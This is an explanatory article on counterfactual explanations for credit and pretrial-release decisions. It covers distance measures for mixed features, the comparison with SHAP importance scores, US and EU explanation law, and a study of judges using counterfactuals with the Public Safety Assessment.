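# Counterfactual explanations for bail and loan decisions with discrete and mixed features

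## What a counterfactual explanation is, and what bail and loan data look like

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different about a person for a model to decide their case the other way. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, the explanation might be that they would have got it with two fewer open loans. Counterfactual explanations are part of explainable machine learning, which tries to make the outputs of statistical models understandable to people. Most work on these explanations concerns consequential decisions, meaning those that seriously affect one person, such as a loan refusal or detention before trial.

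The standard formulation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), written during a European debate over whether the law obliges companies to explain automated decisions. In their example, a lender refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant at £45,000. Counterfactuals are appealing because they describe how a decision depended on facts about the person, so nobody has to understand the model. Even the small neural network in their experiments had 941 weights, and larger ones have millions, which no one can usefully describe to a loan applicant. Wachter and colleagues think counterfactuals can help people understand a decision, contest it, and change something to get a better one next time.

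An invented lender makes this concrete. Its model computes

score = 0.1 × income (in thousands) − open loans + job term − 2 (only if there was a past default) − 2

where the job term is 1 for a salaried applicant, 0 for a self-employed one and −1 for an unemployed one. The lender approves at 0 or above. Our applicant earns 30,000, has three open loans, works for herself and has never defaulted, so her score is 3 − 3 + 0 − 2 = −2, and the lender refuses her.

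Any changed version of her record that scores 0 or more is a counterfactual. There are many, and some are far from her actual record, such as one in which she earns a million. She presumably wants the *nearest* counterfactual, the one at the smallest distance from her actual record, so someone has to define distance. Wachter and colleagues borrow the idea of nearness from philosophers, who analyse "if things had been otherwise" by considering the closest possible world in which they were.

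### The objective

Write x for the applicant's record, x′ for a changed record, f for the model's score, s for the score she needs and d for a distance. Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − s)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalises missing the wanted score, the distance penalises straying from the real person, and λ sets the weight of the first penalty relative to the second. In practice they solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time until f(x′) is close enough to s. Minimising (f(x′) − s)² + λ·d(x, x′), which puts the weight on the distance instead, gives the same solutions, but λ then has to be lowered rather than raised. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, state the objective more generally, as any loss for missing the wanted outcome plus a distance.

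If only income changes, by r thousand, with distance measured as r/100 and s set to 0, the quantity to minimise is λ(0.1r − 2)² + r/100. When λ is 0.025 or less, the best r is zero, because the penalty for a refusal is too small to justify changing the record. At λ = 1, the best r is a raise of 19,500, which brings the score to −0.05. At λ = 10, it is a raise of 19,950, which brings the score to −0.005. The score gets closer to 0 as λ grows but never reaches it, so an applicant who followed the λ = 10 answer and earned exactly 49,950 would be refused again. Anyone using the method on a hard threshold has to aim slightly past it or check the answer afterwards.

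Wachter and colleagues minimise the objective with the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks. It follows the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input improves the objective fastest. They start it from several random points because it can get stuck in a local minimum. They suggest showing people several of the resulting answers, since the nearest one may depend on a fact that is correct and that the person cannot change. This method requires a smooth model and inputs that can change by tiny amounts. Income can change this way, but the number of open loans changes only in whole numbers, and "self-employed" is a category with no values in between.

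### Features that are not plain numbers

Records about people nearly always mix several types of features, which the literature calls heterogeneous features. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) lists real numbers, integers, yes/no values, unordered categories such as blood type, and ordered categories such as age group. In the loan example, income is a real number, the number of open loans is an integer, past default is a yes/no value, and job is a category.

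Most models accept only numbers, so the modeller has to encode the categories. One-hot encoding writes a category as a list of 0s with a single 1. For example, salaried becomes (1, 0, 0), self-employed (0, 1, 0) and unemployed (0, 0, 1). Thermometer encoding, which is for ordered categories, puts a 1 at every level up to and including the person's own. On a scale of four education levels, someone at the second has (1, 1, 0, 0).

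Each encoding has a rule that a counterfactual search must follow. One-hot entries must be 0 or 1 and add up to 1. In a thermometer encoding, no entry may exceed the one before it, so (1, 0, 1, 0) is invalid. A search that treats the entries as free real numbers will readily break these rules. In the loan model, it could set the "salaried" entry to 2 and the other two to 0, which adds 2 to the score and gets our applicant approved with values that no real applicant could have.

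Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with one of their data sets, which covers law students. Their network predicts first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. The data code race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. Capping the values between 0 and 1 would still have allowed fractions, so they searched once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then kept the nearer of the two results. This works for one yes/no feature, but ten such features would require 1,024 searches.

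### How far is far?

The law-student data also show how strongly a counterfactual depends on the choice of d. One student had a predicted grade above average, and the counterfactual had to bring the prediction down to exactly average. Under the ordinary squared distance, with race held at a valid value, it changed the student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6 and barely changed the exam score. Grade averages span a few points and exam scores span dozens, so in raw units even a drastic change to the grade average counts as a small distance.

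To fix this, Wachter and colleagues divide each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people's values from the median, and add up the results. With this distance, the same student keeps the 3.7, and the exam score falls from 48.0 to 32.4. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps explanations short. But the median absolute deviation can be 0 for yes/no features, and the formula then divides by zero. For example, if fewer than half of the applicants have a past default, both the median and the typical distance from it are 0.

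A distance made for mixed data avoids this by treating each type separately. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, give every feature a change between 0 and 1:

- for a number or an ordered category, the size of the change divided by the feature's range in the data;
- for an unordered category, 0 if it stays the same and 1 if it changes.

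Changes should be counted by feature rather than by one-hot entry, because a switch from self-employed to salaried alters two entries and a sum over the entries would count it twice.

The last step is to combine the changes in each feature into one number. The 1-norm adds them up, the 0-norm counts how many are not zero, and the ∞-norm takes the largest. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues allow any weighted mixture of the three. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022), which presents a fast search method for mixed data, uses the same per-feature rule and adds up the changes.

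Suppose incomes in the lender's data have a range of 100,000 and open loan counts have a range of 10. Here are four ways the applicant could reach a score of exactly 0.

| Change | Sum of changes | Number of changes | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +20,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Close two loans | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Income +10,000 and close one loan | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Salaried job and close one loan | 1.1 | 2 | 1 |

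The first three options tie if distance is the sum of the changes. Counting the changed features favours the income rise and the two closed loans, since each alters only one feature. Measuring the largest single change favours the mixed option. Whoever chooses the distance measure therefore chooses the explanation, even though the model and the applicant stay the same.

The ranges matter just as much. If one person in the data had 20 more loans than the person with the fewest, the range would double and closing two loans would add 0.1 to the distance instead of 0.2. That would break the tie, so another person's debts would determine what the lender tells our applicant. Wachter and colleagues prefer the median absolute deviation partly because it resists such outliers. The salaried job looks remote because a change of category always adds 1, as much as moving income across its whole range,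 and nothing about the job market justifies that figure. Counting changes is also flawed because, as Brughmans and colleagues point out, a raise of $200 and a raise of $10,000 each count as one change.

None of these figures measures effort. Karimi and colleagues note in their survey that distance is usually symmetric while effort is not, since spending $500 is easier than saving it. They also describe measures of effort based on percentiles, under which climbing from the 90th to the 95th percentile of school grades can count as harder than climbing from the 50th to the 55th.

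### What makes a counterfactual usable

*Validity* means that the changed record gets the other decision. Closing one loan brings our applicant's score to −1, which does not change the decision, so it is not a valid counterfactual. The income of 49,950 from the gradient search is not valid either.

*Coverage* is the share of people for whom a method returns a usable counterfactual. A method that changes only income, and keeps it between 0 and 100,000, can find one for our applicant. It finds none for a self-employed person with the same income, no default and nine loans, who would need an income of 110,000. Brughmans and colleagues insist that lenders need full coverage because American law requires reasons for every refusal. They add that people using a model, such as customs officers looking for fraud, may take a missing explanation as a sign that the model is unsure.

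A counterfactual is *plausible* if the changed record could describe a real person. Karimi and colleagues' survey separates three standards of plausibility. The loosest requires only legal values, which rules out minus one loan. A stricter one requires the record to come from a well-populated part of the data. An unemployed applicant with three loans and an income of 90,000 scores 3 and has a legal value in every column, but there can't be many such people. The third requires the record to be in the data or close to a typical case. Features also constrain each other over time. Ferrario and Loi object to a counterfactual that changes a high-school diploma to a master's degree but leaves the person's age unchanged.

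*Actionability* asks whether this person could make the change, and it comes apart from plausibility more often than one might expect. Consider a neighbour of our applicant with the same income and job, one open loan and a past default. The neighbour's score is 3 − 1 + 0 − 2 − 2 = −2, and without the default it would be 0. Plenty of people have never defaulted, so the changed record is entirely plausible, but the neighbour can't go back and repay. There is a middle class of features too, which can change but not by direct action. A credit score is one: it moves when a person pays off debts regularly. And what counts as actionable depends on who is asking, as Ferrario and Loi note, since an extra $10,000 a year is a modest matter for an affluent applicant and a daunting one for a poor one. (Usage is not uniform here. The paper of Karimi, Barthe and colleagues treats actionability as a part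 of plausibility.)

*Recourse* is a person's ability to get the wanted decision by changing features they control. If our applicant can pay off two loans, she has recourse. If her debts and income are fixed and all she can do is take a salaried job, her score only reaches −1 and she has no recourse, even though there are many counterfactuals for her case.

Recourse also involves causes, which the objective above ignores. The survey splits the refused applicant's question into what profile would have got the loan and what actions would have produced that profile. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the example of a homeowner who wants to pay for a renovation. The two answers can differ. If the salaried job open to our applicant pays 40,000, taking it changes both her job term and her income. Her score becomes 4 − 3 + 1 − 2 = 0, and she need not close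 any loans. The last row of the table requires more of her than necessary because it holds her income fixed while her job changes.

Wachter and colleagues knowingly treat features as independent, and they give two reasons. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience. They also note that counterfactuals can help people find mistakes in their records, and a clerical error in the loan count doesn't change the recorded income. This defense seems right when a counterfactual is used to contest a decision, but it is much weaker when the counterfactual is used as advice on what to do next. A lender that provides counterfactuals should say which use it intends.

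A counterfactual explanation can leave out features that affect the decision. "Close two loans" does not mention the applicant's job, but the job term in the formula affects everyone. In the law-student data, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on it. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

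### The data behind the experiments

Researchers seldom get to test their methods on a bank's or a court's own records. Instead, they use a few public datasets. Karimi and colleagues' survey lists Adult, German Credit, HELOC and COMPAS among the most common.

- Adult holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, with 14 features such as age, education and occupation. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), the label tells whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.
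- Credit default, the "Credit" data of Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, records card customers' bills and payments over several months along with age, sex, education and marital status. The label tells whether the customer defaulted in the following month.
- German Credit has 1,000 records with 20 features, the figures in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025). They describe borrowers at a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and the label tells whether the borrower paid every instalment on time.
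- HELOC records the credit histories of homeowners who applied for a home-equity line of credit, a loan secured on the house. The label tells whether they fell seriously behind on payments within two years.
- COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial risk tool scored in 2013 and 2014. The label tells whether a jail booked the person for a new offence within two years, which is a record of arrests and not of crimes.

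Each of these labels records something that happened to a person, not a decision by a lender or a judge. A model learns to predict the label, and the researcher then treats one prediction as the approval or the release. For the credit tables, this is a fair imitation of how lenders work, although German Credit includes only people the bank had already lent to, so it has no refused applicants. The approach fits Adult less well because that table contains no loans, though papers on counterfactuals, including one by Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, present it as loan-approval data. A counterfactual on Adult shows what would make a model classify a person as a high earner. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey that documents more than 200 such tables, calls this prediction task contrived and adds that model accuracy is very sensitive to where the $50,000 income threshold is set.

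Errors in a dataset's documentation matter more for explanations than for most other work. The popular release of German Credit reverses the labels of the foreign-worker feature, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. This doesn't affect a model's accuracy, because the model uses only the codes. But a counterfactual explanation translates the codes back into words, so a person given one that changed this feature would read the opposite of what the model had learned.

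## A refused credit application and the reasons the applicant is given

A lender can explain a refusal in several ways. American lenders have long sent a list of principal reasons, such as "length of employment" or "bankruptcy". Software for explaining models usually gives each feature an importance score, which measures how much that feature raised or lowered the model's output. A counterfactual describes what would have changed the decision. These three explanations of the same refusal can give an applicant quite different ideas of what went wrong.

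Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, compared importance scores with counterfactuals on 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. All the loans ran for three years at 13% interest. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the loans to turn a weighted sum of 12 features into a probability of default. A simulated lender refused anyone in the other 30% whose predicted probability of default was above 23%.

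One refused applicant had asked for $28,000, $16,122 more than the average. The applicant's income was $9,065 below average and their credit history was 92 months shorter than average. A list of principal reasons might read "loan amount, income, length of credit history". The importance scores put loan amount first. The counterfactual search found six explanations. According to two of them, the lender would have approved the application if the loan amount had been average, or if income and credit history had both been average. Only the counterfactuals show that an average loan amount would have been enough by itself and that an average income would not.

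These explanations differ slightly from the nearest counterfactuals described earlier. Fernández-Loría and colleagues choose a replacement value for each feature in advance, in this case the average. They then look for a set of features where replacing all of them changes the decision but replacing only some does not. So the applicant learns that the lender would have approved about $11,900, the average loan, but not whether it would have approved $20,000.

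### How an important feature can have no effect

The best-known importance scores come from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. The calculation starts with every feature at a default value, switches the features to the person's real values one at a time, and measures how much each switch changes the output. These changes depend on the order of the switches, so a feature's Shapley value is the average change in output from switching it, taken over all possible orders.

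The first example in Fernández-Loría and colleagues' paper has three yes/no features, all equal to 1 for the person in question. The score is

A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁A₃ + 10·A₂A₃

and the decision is positive if the score is at least 1. This person scores 22. Switching on A₃ adds 20 if it comes last, 10 if it comes second and nothing if it comes first, so its Shapley value is 10. The other two features get 6 each. A₃ is therefore the most important feature, yet it never affects the decision. If either of the other features is present, the score is already at least 1, and if both are absent, A₃ adds nothing.

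An obvious fix is to compute Shapley values for the decision itself, counted as 1 or 0, instead of the score. A₃ then gets 0, as it should. But three quite different rules now produce identical importance scores:

| Score | Importance of A₁, A₂, A₃ for the decision | What reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing A₁ and A₂ together |
| A₁A₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing A₁, or removing A₂ |
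| A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing any one of the three |

In the last row, removing A₃ reverses the decision even though its importance is zero. Adding A₃ makes the decision positive in some orders and negative in others, and these effects cancel out when averaged.

No lender would use that last formula, but the difference between the first two rows also appeared in the Lending Club data. A second refused applicant would have got the loan with either an average loan amount or an average income. Fernández-Loría and colleagues restricted SHAP to those two features, and each scored 0.5. They then made the lender stricter by lowering its cutoff by 2.5 percentage points, so that the applicant needed both changes, but each feature still scored 0.5. An applicant who relied on the scores and asked only for a smaller loan would have got it from the first lender but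 not the second.

Another problem is that the number of orders grows so fast that SHAP has to sample them. Fernández-Loría and colleagues tested how much this matters using the Facebook Likes of 587,745 Americans, with 10,822 pages as yes/no features. In their example, a fictional firm targeted ads at the 1% of users whom a model rated most likely to be over 50. One targeted user was 34 and had liked 64 pages. Over five runs of SHAP, only Paul McCartney's page made the top three every time. Getting the same top three in every run took eight times as many samples, which raised the time per run from 3 to 21 seconds. The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and found five pages. Without a like for any one of them, the user would not have been targeted. One page was enough because the model gave this user a 42% chance of being over 50, and the cutoff was 41.1%. For 500 targeted users,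 finding one counterfactual per user took about 15 seconds, while running SHAP five times per user took about an hour.

In the last case, a veterans' charity decides which households to write to. One model predicts the chance of a donation, another predicts its size, and the system multiplies the two predictions and picks the top 5% of households. For one of these households, the average size of past gifts had a negative importance score in the model of donation size, which suggests that it counted against sending a letter. But the same feature appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of why the charity would send one.

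These cases show that importance scores can mislead people about decisions. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because apart from the test on 500 users they concern only a handful of people. Provost also co-invented the counterfactual method that the paper extends. The paper is fair to SHAP, though, because it states plainly that importance scores were not designed to explain decisions. A data scientist who wants to know what drives a loan-default model's predictions may still find the scores useful.

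### Do counterfactuals suit tabular data?

There are three arguments for using counterfactuals on tabular data, meaning records with named columns. The search needs only the model's outputs, the applicant understands the features, and the explanation is about the decision itself. I think only the third favours counterfactuals over importance scores.

The search tries replacing each feature, keeps the replacement that moves the score furthest towards the other decision, and adds more replacements in the same way until the decision changes. It needs the model's score, not just a yes or no, but it doesn't need a gradient. This helps in credit, where many models have no useful gradient. The charity's system, for example, multiplied the outputs of two models built from decision trees, whose outputs jump rather than vary smoothly, and the same search worked on it without changes. Working without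 gradients is an advantage over the gradient method but not over importance scores such as SHAP, which also need only the model's outputs.

Importance scores also use the applicant's own features, so familiar features help both methods, but familiar names do not guarantee a sensible explanation. Four of the six counterfactuals for the $28,000 loan describe impossible records. Two replace one end of the applicant's credit-score band and leave the other end alone. A third replaces the monthly payment but not the loan amount, and the "smaller loan" explanation does the reverse. With the interest rate and term fixed, the loan amount determines the payment. An extra $16,122 adds about $543 a month, and the applicant's payment was about $540 above average. The advice to borrow less still works, because a lower payment also helps in this model, but the search did nothing to ensure that. A fifth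 explanation counts it against the applicant that their revolving balance, mostly card debt, was $4,825 *below* average, and the applicant would reasonably wonder why.

The claim that counterfactuals explain the decision is better supported. A lender may accept a risky applicant at a high interest rate because it expects to profit, so explaining the predicted risk may not explain the decision. A counterfactual covers the whole system, including the cutoff and any other models involved. As Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge, it is causal only in a narrow sense. It identifies which inputs led the system to its decision, but doesn't show whether those inputs cause people to default.

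### What the law requires

American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and EU law requires an explanation that a counterfactual can help to provide, but neither requires lenders to give a counterfactual.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, govern the notices lenders send after refusing credit. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Section 1002.9, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, requires the lender's statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

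Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, even if the applicant can't see how a factor such as "age of automobile" relates to creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence." There is no fixed number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help.

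The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. None of this involves checking whether changing the reported factors would have reversed the decision.

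Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that principal reasons and counterfactual explanations serve different purposes. Principal reasons justify a decision by listing the applicant's worst deficiencies, while counterfactual explanations identify small shortfalls that the applicant could fix. They add that it is unclear whether lenders use the two methods described in the commentary.

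This difference creates a legal risk for a lender that sends only the nearest counterfactual. The commentary forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason, but a nearest counterfactual leaves out factors that would take a larger change to fix. Someone with a very short credit history and slightly too many open loans might be told only about the loans. A lender could avoid the problem by sending the principal reasons along with a counterfactual.

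The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026 but left these duties in place. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the reasons in a refusal notice: the rule removes the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special-purpose credit programs. Removing the effects test may still affect what an applicant can do with those reasons. The test covered practices that look neutral but harm a protected group, and a stated reason such as "length of residence" could have been a clue to such a practice. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a lawsuit in the federal court for the District of Columbia that seeks to overturn the rule.

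The CFPB has also withdrawn guidance for lenders that use machine learning. In a 2023 circular, it told lenders with complex models that they could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons were inaccurate or not specific enough. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists that circular among the withdrawals, and the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal of an earlier circular on complex algorithms to 12 May 2025. The explicit warning is no longer in force, but the commentary still requires accurate reasons, so a lender that picks the closest item on a checklist takes the same legal risk as before.

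EU law comes closer to endorsing counterfactuals. The main ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice issued on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

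The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that this gives them a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A complex formula or a description of every step doesn't satisfy that right, because people can't readily understand either. The Court said the Austrian judges could accept, as sufficiently clear, an explanation of how far a change in the woman's data would have led to a different result.

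This closely describes a counterfactual, though the court does not use the word. The judgment permits this form of explanation but does not require it. It also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the company used, and a counterfactual can leave some of that data out, as the earlier loan example showed. A counterfactual alone may therefore be insufficient in Europe for much the same reason as in America.

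The ruling matters for lenders that buy scores from someone else. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* describes the Court's 2023 SCHUFA decision, under which a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone.

Two newer EU laws add to these rights. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, entitles applicants to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks, and to a human review. Article 86 of the AI Act provides for an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers credit scoring because the Act classes this as a high-risk use, so its practical effect depends on when the rules for high-risk uses apply. Neither law refers to counterfactuals,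 but a lender could use one as part of either explanation.

### What a counterfactual takes for granted

Even a lender that follows all these rules can give an applicant bad advice. Barocas and colleagues mainly object that people change features only through actions, which often have side effects on other features. In the earlier loan example, a salaried job also raised the applicant's income, which helped the applicant, but side effects can also hurt an applicant's chances.

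Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands to five points for each year in their current job, and approves scores of 60 or more. Someone who earns $40,000 and has been in the job for three years scores 55. The lender tells her that an extra $5,000 of income would be enough. She finds a new job at $50,000, but her years in the job drop to zero and her score falls to 50. Her raise is twice what the lender suggested, yet she is further from approval. If she had stayed in her old job for another year, she would have reached 60 without a raise. The explanation did not mention her time in the job, so she had no warning that changing jobs could lower her score.

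Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating changes in income together with changes in career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic situation. This would have helped here, but the lender would have to know which changes go together for this applicant. As a statistical substitute, Fernández-Loría and colleagues predict each feature's replacement value from the applicant's other features, rather than using the overall average. They fit the prediction model to people the lender would approve.

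When they did this for the $28,000 loan, the explanation changed completely. The loan amount no longer appeared, because it was now only $123 above the model's prediction for such an applicant. The only explanation left was that the applicant's income was $32,568 lower than predicted. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest this approach for explanations that applicants will use as advice, but here it seems to give worse advice, because borrowing less would have worked and is far easier than finding another $32,568 a year.

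The example also supports Barocas and colleagues' objection about power. Both explanations are true of the same model and the same refusal, and the lender decides which one the applicant sees. It also chooses the outcome that the counterfactual aims at. A loan is rarely a plain yes or no, since it comes with an interest rate, and the changes that would earn an applicant an expensive loan may differ from those that would earn a cheap one. A lender could aim at the rate that brings it the most profit, and the applicant might never learn that a better one was within reach. (Deliberate manipulation of explanations is a further problem, which a later section takes up.)

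Lenders can reduce some of these problems by assigning costs to changes. In Fernández-Loría and colleagues' search, a feature with an infinite cost never appears in an explanation, so a lender can use this setting to avoid advising applicants to change their sex. But Barocas and colleagues point out that this can hide the real grounds for a decision. If a model relied heavily on something the applicant can't change, an explanation limited to changeable features suggests that the refusal was within her control. She might then work on her debts when she should be contesting the decision. Principal reasons are better in this respect, although "length of employment" doesn't show whether her time in the job was too short or too long.

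The same change can also be harder for one person than for another, so to tailor its advice, the lender would have to collect information about people's health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues argue that this would damage the autonomy that explanations are meant to protect. They note that people also reveal private matters to lawyers, who have a legal duty to act in the client's interest. Lenders have no such duty, and Barocas and colleagues think lawmakers should consider imposing one for explanations.

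It is probably best to give applicants several counterfactuals and let them choose, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. Applicants know their own circumstances, so the lender doesn't have to guess or pry. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also see multiple explanations as an advantage, since a lender can rank them by relevance and show only a few. The applicant with 55 points would have been much better off choosing between "earn $5,000 more" and "stay one more year" than being given only the first.

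They would also have revealed that the lender values a year in the job at exactly $5,000 of income. With enough such answers, an outsider could reconstruct the model, so Barocas and colleagues doubt that lenders will offer them freely. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment limits how far a European company can use this risk as an excuse. A company that claims an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

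Some objections concern the model more than the explanation. A model might score people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the target could be worse off. Lenders can prevent this by requiring the score to move in only one direction as a feature increases. Lenders may also retrain the model before the applicant finishes making the changes. Wachter and colleagues propose that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if the model has changed.

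Barocas and colleagues demand that lenders at least disclose how they generate their explanations. This would require little of lenders, and it matters in cases like the $28,000 loan because an applicant who doesn't know what the lender compared her with can't tell whether "income too low" means that no other change would have got her the loan. The commentary to Regulation B lets lenders choose among methods but doesn't require them to tell applicants which one they used.

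## Eight judges and a risk score for pretrial release

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail, at home under supervision, or at home with no conditions. In many courts, the judge first sees a score that estimates the risk of release. An explanation of that score goes to the judge, whereas an explanation of a refused loan goes to the applicant, so counterfactuals have different uses in the two settings.

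### From nine facts to a recommendation

One widely used tool is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), its developers analysed 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions to find the nine facts that best predict missed court dates and new arrests. Court staff take these facts from official records, not from interviews. The formula is public. A guide for courts, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), lists the points for two separate scores:

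| Fact about the defendant | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 |
| Any past conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Past misdemeanor conviction | 0 | 1 |
| Past felony conviction | 0 | 1 |
| Past violent convictions: one or two / three or more | 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 |
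| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | 0 |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | 0 | 2 |

Software adds up each column and converts the total to a score from 1 to 6:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for missing court | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
| Points for a new arrest | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |

A third tally, which also counts whether the current charge is violent, produces a yes-or-no "violence flag".

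Each jurisdiction then draws up its own matrix to turn the scores into a recommendation for the judge, who makes the final decision. The same defendant can therefore get different recommendations in different counties. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, note that the PSA's guidelines advise against ever using it to recommend detention, but that Cook County, Illinois, used it to recommend detention for people with the highest score.

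The study with judges, *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022), used a matrix similar to New Jersey's, with six options from A (release without conditions) to F (no release). One example defendant is over 23 and charged with driving on a suspended licence. He has another charge pending, a past misdemeanor conviction, a past sentence to jail or prison, and one missed court date in the past two years. This gives him 4 points for risk of missing court and 7 for risk of a new arrest, which convert to scores of 4 and 5. The recommendation is D, release with a face-to-face meeting every two weeks.

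Yacoby and colleagues looked for counterfactuals that change a single fact. The table shows the ones they list for this defendant, with scores calculated from the points above.

| Change to the record | Missing court | New arrest | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | D |
| No pending charge | 4 | 3 | B: monthly phone call |
| No missed date in the past two years | 3 | 4 | C: monthly meeting |
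| No past sentence to jail or prison | 4 | 4 | C |
| Two or more missed dates in the past two years | 5 | 5 | E: home detention or electronic monitoring |
| A missed date more than two years ago | 5 | 5 | E |
| Aged 21 or 22 | 4 | 6 | F: no release |

Because the scores move in steps, some changes have no effect. A felony conviction would add a point to the total for the risk of a new arrest, but 7 and 8 points give the same score, so the recommendation would stay at D. If the defendant were 22, the recommendation would change from D to F. A judge who knew only that the tool considers age and felonies would be unlikely to guess this.

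The steps also leave no useful gradient, but this search doesn't need one because a computer can try every combination. The nine facts allow at most 1,728, and only 12 of those differ from a given record in one fact. Yacoby and colleagues also discarded inconsistent records, which is presumably why their list omits the misdemeanor conviction. Deleting it alone would lower the recommendation to C, but the record would then show that the defendant had served a sentence without ever being convicted.

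### What the judges did

Yacoby and colleagues recruited eight sitting state judges, four from a Mountain state and four from a Southwestern one. They had between 3 and 26.5 years on the bench, and all worked in districts that used the PSA. Each judge spent about an hour on a video call, thinking aloud while deciding the cases of invented defendants based on real cases from an Iowa county. For each defendant, the judge saw the charge, the nine facts, the scores and the recommendation, and chose an option from A to F. The judge then saw the counterfactuals and could revise the choice. Changes that would lower the recommendation appeared on the left, and changes that would raise it appeared on the right. Judges completed an average of 4.4 cases.

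All eight judges misread the counterfactuals as new information about the defendant. One judge, shown a version with one missed court date instead of two, concluded that the defendant had missed only one. The same judge asked what a hypothetical pending charge was for. The two columns added to the confusion because a defendant can't have both a better and a worse record than before, and several judges asked which column they were supposed to base their answers on.

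When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges disregarded them and kept their original decisions. The paper's title comes from one judge's objection. Another judge said the hypotheticals made them more confident in their original decision.

Yacoby and colleagues had noticed this pattern after the first four judges, so they coached the other four. They showed them a sample case and had them explain the counterfactuals back. They also suggested that a judge who thought a missed court date deserved little weight could use a counterfactual to see what the tool would recommend without it. The coached judges understood the explanations during training, but afterward they mostly responded as the first four had. The appendix to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* reports that judges also passed a short comprehension test, although half needed a second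 try at one question. They still misread the explanations when working through cases.

One judge did say a counterfactual might matter if a single change moved the recommendation several steps, in which case the judge would ask questions about the tool's arithmetic. The researchers had hoped for roughly this response. But the judge's first reaction to such a jump was to worry that the original recommendation was not restrictive *enough*, so showing that a score is fragile won't necessarily help the defendant.

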